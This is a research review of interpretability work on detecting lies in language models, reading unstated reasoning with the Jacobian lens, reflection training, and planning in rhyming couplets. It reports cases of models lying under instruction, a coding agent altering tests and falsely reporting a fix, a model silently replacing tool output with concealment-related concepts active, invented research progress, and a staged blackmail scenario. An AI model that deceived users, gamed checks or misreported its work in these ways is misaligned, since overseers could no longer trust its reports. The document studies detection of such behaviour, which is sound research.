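Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests lie detectors on several kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models, in seven datasets. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark counts a statement as a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false. A model's belief is whatever it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. Among the instructed lies, for example, a reply counts as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judges correctly (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

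A working monitor needs a threshold, whereas AUROC only measures ranking. The benchmark uses a threshold that flags 1% of replies to ordinary requests. If one reply in a thousand is a lie, this still produces about ten false alarms for every lie, even if the detector catches every lie. At this threshold, probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions were close to chance on most of the datasets. Al Zami and colleagues also trained separate probes on six datasets for Llama 3.3 70B. Their average AUROC was 0.98 on the dataset each was trained on and 0.73 on the others.

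In the hardest dataset, the model has to say whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. It often says it does not, even though it has answered the question correctly elsewhere. The benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, far worse than guessing. Moustafa and colleagues found much the same in Mistral Small 3.1 24B, where five kinds of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19. Reversing the scores would give a good detector for this dataset, but one would have to know in advance to reverse them.

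Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a false denial of knowledge in the opposite way from an ordinary fabrication. The wording of the replies may be a simpler explanation. In the Llama data, 125 of the 139 lies denied knowing the answer, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. Classifying replies solely by whether they deny knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that happens to give low scores to such denials will therefore do very badly on this dataset, regardless of how the model represents lying. Wording may also account for much of the 0.94 to 0.95 that Moustafa and colleagues reached by training a probe on half of the Mistral version and testing it on the other half.

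To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." They had built several detectors from the activations of models playing deceptive and honest characters. The best of these had worked well on most of the Llama datasets, but the three main detectors scored only about 0.72 on the identical sentences, which is within the range of scores for random directions.

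A different direction did better. The researchers took 60 questions whose answers the model knew and 60 that nobody could answer, put the same denial after each, and subtracted the average activations:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{knows}} - \bar{h}_{\text{cannot know}}.$$

On the identical sentences, this direction scored 0.79 for Llama and 0.84 for Mistral, both above the random range. The score was barely above that range for Qwen 2.5 72B and within it for Gemma 3 27B, where the test included only 34 lies. The lies and the honest denials also answered different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the subject of the question. At best, it detects that the model knows the answer, much like the known-entity features in Haiku. It does not represent the lie itself, though someone who also reads the reply can infer that the model is lying.

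More elaborate methods have not solved the problem. Across four of the datasets, the probe based on a follow-up question averaged an AUROC of 0.41 on Mistral, although Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found a similar probe to be almost perfect. In Gemma 2 27B, sparse autoencoder features did about as well as ordinary activations. Al Zami and colleagues also set the threshold separately for each dataset so that it flagged 1% of the honest replies. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught even half of the lies on any of the four models.

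### Are the examples really deception?

These scores are reliable only if the labels are correct. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system tries to give somebody a false belief to achieve a goal. Labelling a reply this way requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals, and the same behaviour often fits several combinations of the two.

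Some deception is a reflex, as when a stick insect fools predators without trying to. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be responding to the name without aiming to make Alice believe anything. To find out, researchers would have to change the situation, for instance by making it obvious that Alice already knows the answer, and see whether the model adapts.

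Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, in which a secret agent has a reason to hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini wrote a piece of fiction describing the agent's posture and gaze before he assures the president that the documents are safe. MASK would count this as dishonest, but a novelist who writes dialogue for a liar is not lying to the reader. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. The insider trading scenario also gives the model a part to play, so it has a similar problem.

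A prompt may change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, the researchers found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. If the first prompt really changed Gemini's belief, "I am Qwen" was a mistake and not a lie. One of the Liars' Bench datasets uses a similar set-up, in which models make false claims about their own identity.

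Perhaps the most practical remedy is to ignore intent and count any statement the model believes to be false as a lie, as Liars' Bench does. Labelling lies this way assumes that the model holds the same belief under the test prompt as under a neutral one. It can also include answers that hardly seem deceptive. For example, on a question from an earlier version of the benchmark's hazardous-question data, Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong answer and immediately explained that this was a deliberate attempt to obstruct the user.

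The same doubt applies to the dataset on which probes did worst. If safety training has turned "I do not know the answer" into a stock refusal, the model may not represent the reply as a lie, and a probe would be right not to flag it. Poor results on this dataset could therefore be due to either bad detectors or bad labels.

Another remedy is to take labels from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If a model writes that it plans to deceive the user, the label is usually clear. But a probe could do well on such examples by detecting explicit mentions of deception, and it would then miss deception by a model that does not write down its plan.

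Researchers can also train a model to hold a belief and lie about it, but they still have to check that it holds the belief. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes ways to check, such as looking at what the model writes in its reasoning or does in agentic tasks, and warns that none is sufficient alone. According to Al Zami and colleagues' summary of its findings, models that earlier researchers had trained to lie often did not hold the belief they denied. On new models whose beliefs had been verified, detectors based on activations did much worse, while a judge that read the chain of thought still did well. Some earlier detectors may therefore have succeeded by detecting something other than lying. The result is also evidence against the idea that better labels alone will fix the existing probes.

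Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents, because an agent's actions may contradict what it says. If a coding agent changes a test so that buggy code passes and then reports that it fixed the bug, researchers can compare the report with the changes it made. A mismatch does not show whether the agent intended to mislead anyone, and realistic tasks allow more explanations of an agent's behavior than simple ones do.

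Finally, detectors trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones. Kumar's results with varied styles and the joint training by Ying and colleagues give some reason for hope, but both studies tested kinds of dishonesty that the researchers already knew how to label. Smith and colleagues point out that there is currently no way to check whether detectors generalise to strategic lies, and none of the remedies has changed that. They do not claim that generalisation will fail.

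### Readable directions and the missing path

Most of this evidence comes from reading directions inside the model, and changing those directions has had modest effects. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to an MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong one. Specialised directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average. The general direction reduced it by 0.07, so it may be useful for monitoring but play no part in how the model produces true answers. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that how well deception could be detected did not match how well it could be controlled.

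Al Zami and colleagues got a larger effect by steering Llama 3.3 70B towards the deceptive characters in 27 role-play scenarios. Each scenario gave the model an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it, and steering lowered the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20. But the answers also took on the characters' way of speaking, so steering may have made the model play a part without activating any mechanism for concealment.

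Models may not represent deception with a single variable. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe to detect deceptive arguments, removed the direction it used, and repeated the process on what was left. It found about 20 such directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion. Many of these directions may reflect things that tend to accompany deception, such as tone or subject matter. In Kumar's experiments, a single direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80.

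Only the work on attention heads begins to describe how a prompt leads to a lie inside a model. It covers lies the model was instructed to tell, and the models it names date from 2023 and 2024. It does not connect the heads to the parts of the model that recall the relevant fact, or explain how a model would come to lie without an instruction. Anthropic has since reported features related to concealment in Claude Mythos Preview, a far more capable model, but identifying features does not show how a prompt leads to a lie either.

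## Can reasoning that a model does not state be seen inside it?

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the attribution graph for the sum shows Haiku working out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer on parallel paths and then combining them.

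Haiku's explanation was probably wrong, since suppressing features on these paths changed the answer roughly as the graph predicts. It was probably not a lie, because nothing suggests that Haiku represented the real method and hid it. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to calculate sums through a separate process. If so, nothing in training made the explanation match the method.

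### Written steps that did not lead to the answer

People often read a model's chain of thought to check how it reached its conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues traced three problems in which Haiku wrote an intermediate step. In one, Haiku had to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. It wrote that the square root was 0.8, and the graph contained a real calculation, with features for 64 leading to features for its square root.

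In the other two problems, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, again multiply by 5 and round down. It cannot work out such a cosine without a calculator. In one problem it stated a value anyway, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In the other, the user claimed to have solved the problem by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5, so Haiku had worked backwards from the answer it was supposed to check.

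To test these accounts, the researchers inhibited features in each case. The square root depended on the features for 64, and the cosine in the version with a hint depended on the features for the user's answer. The guessed cosine did not clearly depend on any part of the prompt. When the researchers changed the number in the hint, Haiku changed the cosine to fit. This test is the most convincing because it needs no replacement model or artificial activations. The evidence that Haiku guessed the other cosine is weaker, because the graph leaves out much of the model's computation and could have missed a calculation.

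Anthropic used attribution graphs again in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. One investigation covered cases where a tool returned a wrong result and Opus instead reported the answer it had expected. The graphs suggested that Opus had computed its own answer before the tool returned its result, and drew on that answer when it responded.

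### The Jacobian lens

An attribution graph takes a lot of work and covers only one prompt. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which takes much less work and turns an activation into a ranked list of words. They tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) and repeated the main experiments on Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) and Opus 4.5 (November 2025).

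An older technique, the logit lens, takes the residual stream from a middle layer and converts it into token scores as if it came from the last layer. It works badly in earlier layers, where the model represents information differently. The J-lens corrects for this difference. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and let $h_{\text{final},t'}$ be the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. The Jacobian, which attribution graphs also use, here gives the change at the end that would follow from a small change in the middle. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over a thousand short texts similar to a model's training data:

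$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

A Jacobian from one prompt would mix a concept's general tendency to make the model say a word with whatever the model is using the concept for at that moment. Averaging is meant to leave only the general tendency. To read an activation, the researchers compute

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right),$$

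where norm is the model's usual rescaling, $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the final residual stream into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The tokens at the top of the list are the ones the activation would, on average, dispose the model to produce, now or later in the text.

In one demonstration, the researchers told Sonnet to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. They read the activations in the middle of the word "crookedly". The top words included "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last few layers the rest of "crookedly". The output contained only the copied sentence.

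Targets almost never appeared in the readout when the prompt left them out, but merely mentioning a target had nearly the same effect as telling the model to concentrate on it. A word may therefore appear only because the prompt mentioned it, and this kind of readout does not show how far the model followed the instruction.

Each row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$ is a vector for one token, which the researchers call a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so by mixing enough of these vectors one could build any activation at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a few of them can produce:

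$$\left\{\sum_i a_i v_i \;:\; a_i \ge 0,\ \text{at most } k \text{ of the } a_i \text{ above zero}\right\}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector for token $i$ and $a_i$ is its strength. The limit $k$ is usually no higher than 25, because about 25 vectors are typically active at once. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and it never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The interesting content was in Sonnet's middle layers, since readouts from the first third were mostly noise and those from the last few layers mostly gave the next token.

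### Swapping a concept the model has not mentioned

Sonnet completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it does appear in the J-lens readout. To find out whether the answer depended on it, the researchers exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation. If $V$ is a matrix with the two J-lens vectors as its columns, the new activation is

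$$h' = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right), \qquad c = V^{+}h,$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ contains the amounts of the two vectors in $h$, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. The rest of the activation stays as it was. After the swap, Sonnet answered "6".

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 factual questions with one unstated step, replacing the concept in that step with a random one of the same type. The model's top answer changed to match the new concept in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

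Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that Sonnet used the animal before it had computed the answer. If the "spider" vector had already contained some of "8", and the "ant" vector some of "6", exchanging them would have changed the answer without any reasoning about legs. In that case, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

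The researchers also tested whether any vector for the concept might work equally well, inside the J-space or outside it. For 90 prompts, they built a vector for each unstated concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and subtracting the average for all the concepts. The J-space part of such a vector usually explained only 10–15% of its variance. Yet swapping this part produced the expected answer on 61% of prompts, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors.

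Swapping everything else in the vector worked on 28% of prompts. When the researchers also held the concept's J-space values at their original levels, the figure fell to 6%, so most of the remaining effect had passed through the J-space too. This is good evidence that the small part of the vector visible to the lens has much of the causal effect on the model's answers to such questions, although swapping that part failed on a substantial minority of prompts.

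The same holds when a model has to use one concept in several ways. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how swapping "France" for "China" changed Sonnet's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and the yuan. This example worked better than most. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the readout before the swap. Swaps succeeded most often for countries and least often for number words, so either the models handle small numbers outside the J-space or their vectors for numbers do not match those of the number words.

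With larger numbers, the lens sometimes showed intermediate results in the right order. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the number 21 reached the top of Opus 4.5's readout first, 42 about eight percent of the model's depth later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Patching activations confirmed that each number mattered at around the depth where it appeared. Unlike Haiku's explanation of 36+59, this record of the steps comes from the activations. But it lists only the result of each step, and showing how the model got from one to the next would still require a graph.

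### Computation that the lens does not show

A model can also use information that never appears in a readout. When Sonnet continues a passage with lines of even width, it has to track the line's length to know where to break it. Sonnet did this well, but no numbers appeared in the readouts, and a swap that changed every count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the readouts, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The pattern held across eleven passages.

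In other cases the concept was visible but the task did not depend on it. For a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts whatever Sonnet had to do with the text. Swapping it for "French" changed Sonnet's answer when it was asked to name the passage's language, and changed "García Márquez" to "Hugo" when it was asked for a famous author in that language. But Sonnet still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. So the presence or absence of a word in the readout does not show whether the model is using that information.

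Haiku's explanation of its sum may be a similar case. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) suggest that the J-space gives a model only limited access to its own processing. They cite the addition result as support, but add that this is not yet well documented. Their suggestion is plausible, because the line-length example shows that a count can guide the output without being available to report. Confirming it would require a J-lens reading of the addition itself.

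Gurnee and colleagues also removed the J-space's contents more broadly, deleting the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token over a range of layers. They spared the vectors for any word among the model's ten likeliest next tokens, because deleting those would simply have prevented the model from saying its answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the questions with an unstated step fell from almost perfect to near zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given text barely changed. The model became worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets than the smaller Haiku 4.5 with nothing removed.

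Almost any damage to a model might impair tasks that need several steps more than simpler ones, so the experiments on Spanish and line lengths are better evidence for a division of labour than the broad ablation is. They use the same information in every task and change only what the model has to do with it. On school mathematics problems, the broad ablation harmed Sonnet's performance much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues infer that writing down the steps reduces how much the model has to hold in the J-space. Written working can therefore contribute to an answer, although Haiku's cosine example shows that it sometimes only appears to.

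In transcripts from safety audits, readouts have contained assessments that the models did not state:

- An auditing system gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. Opus ignored them and reported invented research progress. While it read the results, the words "fake", "injection" and "fraud" were prominent in the readout, as if it had taken them for a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model.
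- In a case where Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value and did not mention it, "hiding" appeared before the tool had even replied. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. Just after the wrong output, "secret" appeared.

The same method found words connected with the goals trained into deliberately misaligned models, and words such as "fictional" in a model that recognised it was being tested. The two readings from Opus were not tested with an intervention, so they show only that these concepts were present.

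### Training a model on what it would say if asked

If a model reasons with the same representations it uses to make statements, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even if nobody asks it to say anything. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on ten thousand tasks of the kind used to train Anthropic's models, stopped it at a random turn in each, and inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They gave Haiku twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company's models should behave, and had it answer with a reflection on the task in its own words. They then deleted the principles and trained Haiku on the reflections alone. The training never rewarded Haiku for behaving differently in the tasks,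 and the later tests contained no request to reflect.

In one test, Haiku had to summarise the progress of an agent that had looked for a software bug, failed to find one and created a fake. In the other, a system prompt gave Haiku a professional role with a hidden instruction to deceive, for example by exaggerating legal risks to bring in larger fees. A language model graded the replies from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). The researchers then deleted the J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection that had become more prominent after training, and repeated both tests.

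| Average dishonesty score | Faked bug | Hidden instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Haiku 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original, vectors deleted | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained on reflections | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained, vectors deleted | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The improvement alone would be weak evidence for the theory, because training on thousands of passages about honesty might make a model more honest through some other mechanism. The deletions test the proposed mechanism more directly. They reversed most of the improvement in the faked-bug case and had no effect on the original model, as the theory predicts if training had led the model to use these concepts in the J-space.

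The results for hidden instructions are less clear. Deleting the vectors raised the trained model's score by 0.18 but also raised the original model's by 0.10, so part of the effect came from removing concepts that help Haiku behave honestly with or without the training. The trained model also remained considerably more honest than the original, so some of the improvement must depend on other words or on something the lens does not detect.

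### What outside researchers found

Dehaene and colleagues, outside researchers whom Anthropic invited to comment before publication, suggested adapting a psychological test in which people have to avoid an obvious response. Gurnee and colleagues then gave Claude a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which implies France without naming it. They asked it either to name the implied concept or to give a different one of the same type. Deleting the concept's J-lens vector in the later layers of the J-space's range made the model less likely to say the word under either instruction. Deleting it in the earlier layers barely affected naming, but the model said the word about five times as often when asked for a different one. The same word in a readout can therefore play different roles at different depths.

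Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, in a commentary alongside that of Dehaene and colleagues, accept that the experiments identify representations that models can report and reason with. They are less sure that these representations form a single system. The J-lens selects vectors for their influence on later words, so their wide effects inside the model are not surprising. Some might be used for arithmetic and others for creative writing, through separate mechanisms.

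The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues selected the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and accurately. They then added a concept such as "lightning" to the activations on a user's message and asked the model whether it detected an inserted thought. The model named the concept 54% of the time normally, but only 9% of the time with these heads disabled. Disabling the same number of random heads in those layers did not reduce the rate. Butlin and colleagues find the evidence inconclusive because the heads were chosen by their average scores and may each carry only some of the vectors. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how a concept first enters the J-space.

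Anthropic released its code, and results on other models have been mixed. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for the invited commentary. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel applied Anthropic's code to open models and found no clear division into early, middle and late layers. A newsletter article, *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, describes Nanda's results as more positive than Hoel's. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also includes a small worked example on an open model.

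Model size could explain the disagreement, since Gurnee and colleagues studied large commercial models and do not know whether smaller ones have an equally developed J-space. But they concede that they drew the boundary between the middle and last layers partly after seeing the data. Hoel's result is a reason not to assume that the same layers are informative in every model.

Hoel also objects that the older logit lens already finds much of the same structure, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. But in their comparisons, the J-lens recovered more of the known intermediate concepts on all six sets of prompts. On questions with an unstated step, deleting the J-lens vectors also disturbed the output about twice as much as deleting the logit lens vectors. The difference matters most in the earlier part of the J-space's range, where the logit lens often returns fragments of words.

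### Concepts that need more than one word

The J-lens has one vector for each token, so it cannot directly name a concept that takes several. A prompt injection shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and blackmail only as "black". Butlin and colleagues point out that a vocabulary may also contain several tokens for one concept, such as "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien". The number of active tokens can therefore differ from the number of concepts. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model relates them. If "threat" and "user" appear together, the model could be representing a threat to the user or a threat from the user.

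Gurnee and colleagues built a variant of the J-lens, called the template lens, for about 12,700 common words of any token length. For each word, they had Claude write passages that lead up to it, then averaged the activations just before the word would appear. After some statistical adjustment, this gave a vector they could read and swap like the J-lens vectors. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the template-lens vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not produce this change. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but it sometimes showed the final answer too early instead of the step leading to it.

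An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in sentences. Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs), introduced in May 2026, train two models together. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The pair's success is measured by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

This training does not require the text to be true. For example, the two models might come to use an invented detail as a code for something else in the activation. The second model would then rebuild the activation correctly from a description that misleads a human reader. Gurnee and colleagues consider such inventions a particular risk because the two models learn together.

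Their alternative, the oracle lens, reduces this risk by first training the model that rebuilds activations and then keeping it fixed. That model can rebuild an activation only by adding together vectors for phrases, so the describing model and the rebuilding model cannot develop a private code. While Haiku 4.5 read an email in a staged blackmail scenario, the oracle lens produced phrases such as "expose his affair and", which are far more informative than "black". But it accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations (after statistical rescaling) and reconstructed them considerably less accurately than NLAs do. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that its descriptions contain less invented content, which is reasonable given how it works but is not a measured result.

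Researchers cannot easily measure how often either method invents details, because they rarely have an independent record of what an activation contains. Nanda was not confident enough in NLAs to accept them as a standard for judging the J-lens case studies. In a forum comment responding to his doubts, Viswanath reports adding known concepts to the activations so that the NLA's output could be checked against them. The NLA named the added concepts and produced no false positives in four control conditions, one of which had nothing added. It named concepts both inside and outside the J-space, whereas the model itself reported only those inside. Viswanath notes that the insertions were artificial and that the next step is to test natural activations. Recognising one added concept is also easier than describing an ordinary activation in several sentences, any of which could contain a false detail.

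## Do models set a target and work towards it?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 can use the unstated concept "spider" to answer a question about legs, but it uses the concept immediately. A model that plans represents something it will write later and chooses the words in between to lead up to it. This is about the simplest kind of goal that researchers can test for. Rhyming verse suits the test because the rhyme restricts the last word of a line well before the model writes it.

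*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. A probe that can read a future word from the activations does not establish either part. For example, if a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict its output far ahead, even though the task requires no plan.

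### "Rabbit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" ran through the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, writing word by word and choosing a rhyme only at the end.

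To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, one token position at a time. The probability of the last word changed only when they did this at the line break. Suppression could have had an effect only there, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active nowhere else. But the added "green" feature could have changed the probability from other positions too, and it did not.

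The features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. In a graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which promoted "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and let Haiku write the line again, it changed the sentence so that it led to the other rhyme, "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. A first line about moonlight led to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". A poem about a bot named Claude continued "who tried to be helpful and green", so the injected word could decide the ending even when it made little sense. (One of the examples they list as a success actually ends in "hare".)

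The 70% figure measures how well an artificial target controls the line, not how often Haiku plans unaided. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may have improvised, or the cross-layer transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

### Could Haiku have been improvising?

The change in the last word shows that Haiku later uses the "rabbit" features active at the line break, so they are not just an unused association with "carrot" and "grab it" earlier in the text. But Haiku could still carry a few candidate rhymes forward and use them only when it reaches the end of the line, in which case they would not shape the words before the rhyme.

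The suppression experiment is the best evidence against this, because it changed words that came before the rhyme, and the new words led to "habit". The injections are weaker evidence because adding "rabbit" to the activations may simply make Haiku write about rabbits, whereas suppression removes something Haiku had produced itself. However, the detailed evidence comes from one couplet.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6. Their activation verbalizer, which turns activations into text, described the line break as leading to a joke about a rabbit and included invented scraps of verse. In this description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then turned both versions back into activations and added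 the difference at the line break. When they added it with enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Opus may also have been recalling the couplet's second line. Without steering, it wrote the same line as Haiku, which had been public for about ten months when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The experiment still shows that the activation at the line break affects the ending, but a new couplet would have been a better test of planning. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also redirected a planned rhyme by swapping concepts in the J-space.

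### Rhymes in open models

Other researchers cannot repeat the Haiku experiments because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method in *What's the plan?* on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For example, to change a couplet's rhyme from "-ick" to "-ain", they averaged the activations at the end of first lines with each rhyme, multiplied the difference between the two averages by 1.5 and added the result at a single token. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

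Maar and colleagues tested backward planning by deleting the first line and the final word of the second, then having the model complete what remained. If the model had prepared for the rhyme, the wording of the second line alone should make that rhyme more likely. Every model produced the rhyme more often than chance, and the effect was about as strong for the new rhyme in lines written under steering as for the original rhyme in ordinary lines. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters.

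That conclusion depends on where the vector worked. It worked at the last word of the first line in all the models, but had a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The last word sets the rhyme, so steering there is much like editing the prompt. A model could draw on that word whenever it needed a rhyme, without having chosen anything in advance.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested the line break directly in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. In many models, probes could read the coming rhyme from the activation there, and they did so better in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced that activation with one from a prompt that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of completions took the new rhyme. The effect was close to zero in every other model, including Llama 3.1 70B, although replacing the activation on the last word worked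 well in most of them. The probes had found information that those models did not use at the line break.

Ma and Rui also found that five attention heads in Gemma 3 27B help carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Replacing only what these heads copied from the last word produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, while random sets of heads had no effect. The figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval around the 63% runs from 48% to 78%. The test covers only the final rhyme, but Maar and colleagues found that steering this model at the line break also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. Together, the two studies make Gemma 3 27B the best open model to compare with Haiku.

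Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, injected features for rhyming words into Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, one position at a time. In one Gemma example, the probability of the injected word "around" jumped from almost zero to 0.457, but only when the injection was at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme. The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of the Haiku result. A corrected version in July 2026 adds that the same intervention at the line break has no effect. The result is not evidence of a plan, because the injection influenced the word only when the model was about to write it.

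### A rhyme without preparation

Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters write rhyming couplets, and found a circuit that is active mainly near the end of the second line. There, features that detect the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

At the end of the first line, the researchers then suppressed the features for that sound and boosted those for another. The larger models wrote the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes, which is evidence of forward planning. The words before the rhyme also changed, but these changes did not make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word and kept steering, the model was as likely to supply the new rhyme after its original line as after the rewritten one.

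Maar and colleagues had found signs of preparation in Qwen3 models too. The results may be compatible, because Hanna and Ameisen kept steering towards the rhyme during their test, which could have hidden a weak effect of the wording. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features in the 14-billion-parameter model that seem to be used for planning short phrases, such as a "night" feature that is active before the model writes "in the night". A model that prepares only two or three words ahead could pass Maar and colleagues' test without planning the whole line.

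*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) found no sign that Gemma 2 2B planned ahead when completing the carrot couplet. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word, where cues for the rhyme sound and for compulsion ("had to grab") combined. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to improvise in this way.

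### Grammar, code and longer reasoning

A shorter test is whether a model chooses correctly between "a" and "an". To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", it has to make that choice before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found that the smallest Qwen3 models always chose "a", and that only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Removing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five greatly improved the answers of models that had got it wrong, but multiplying random features did not help.

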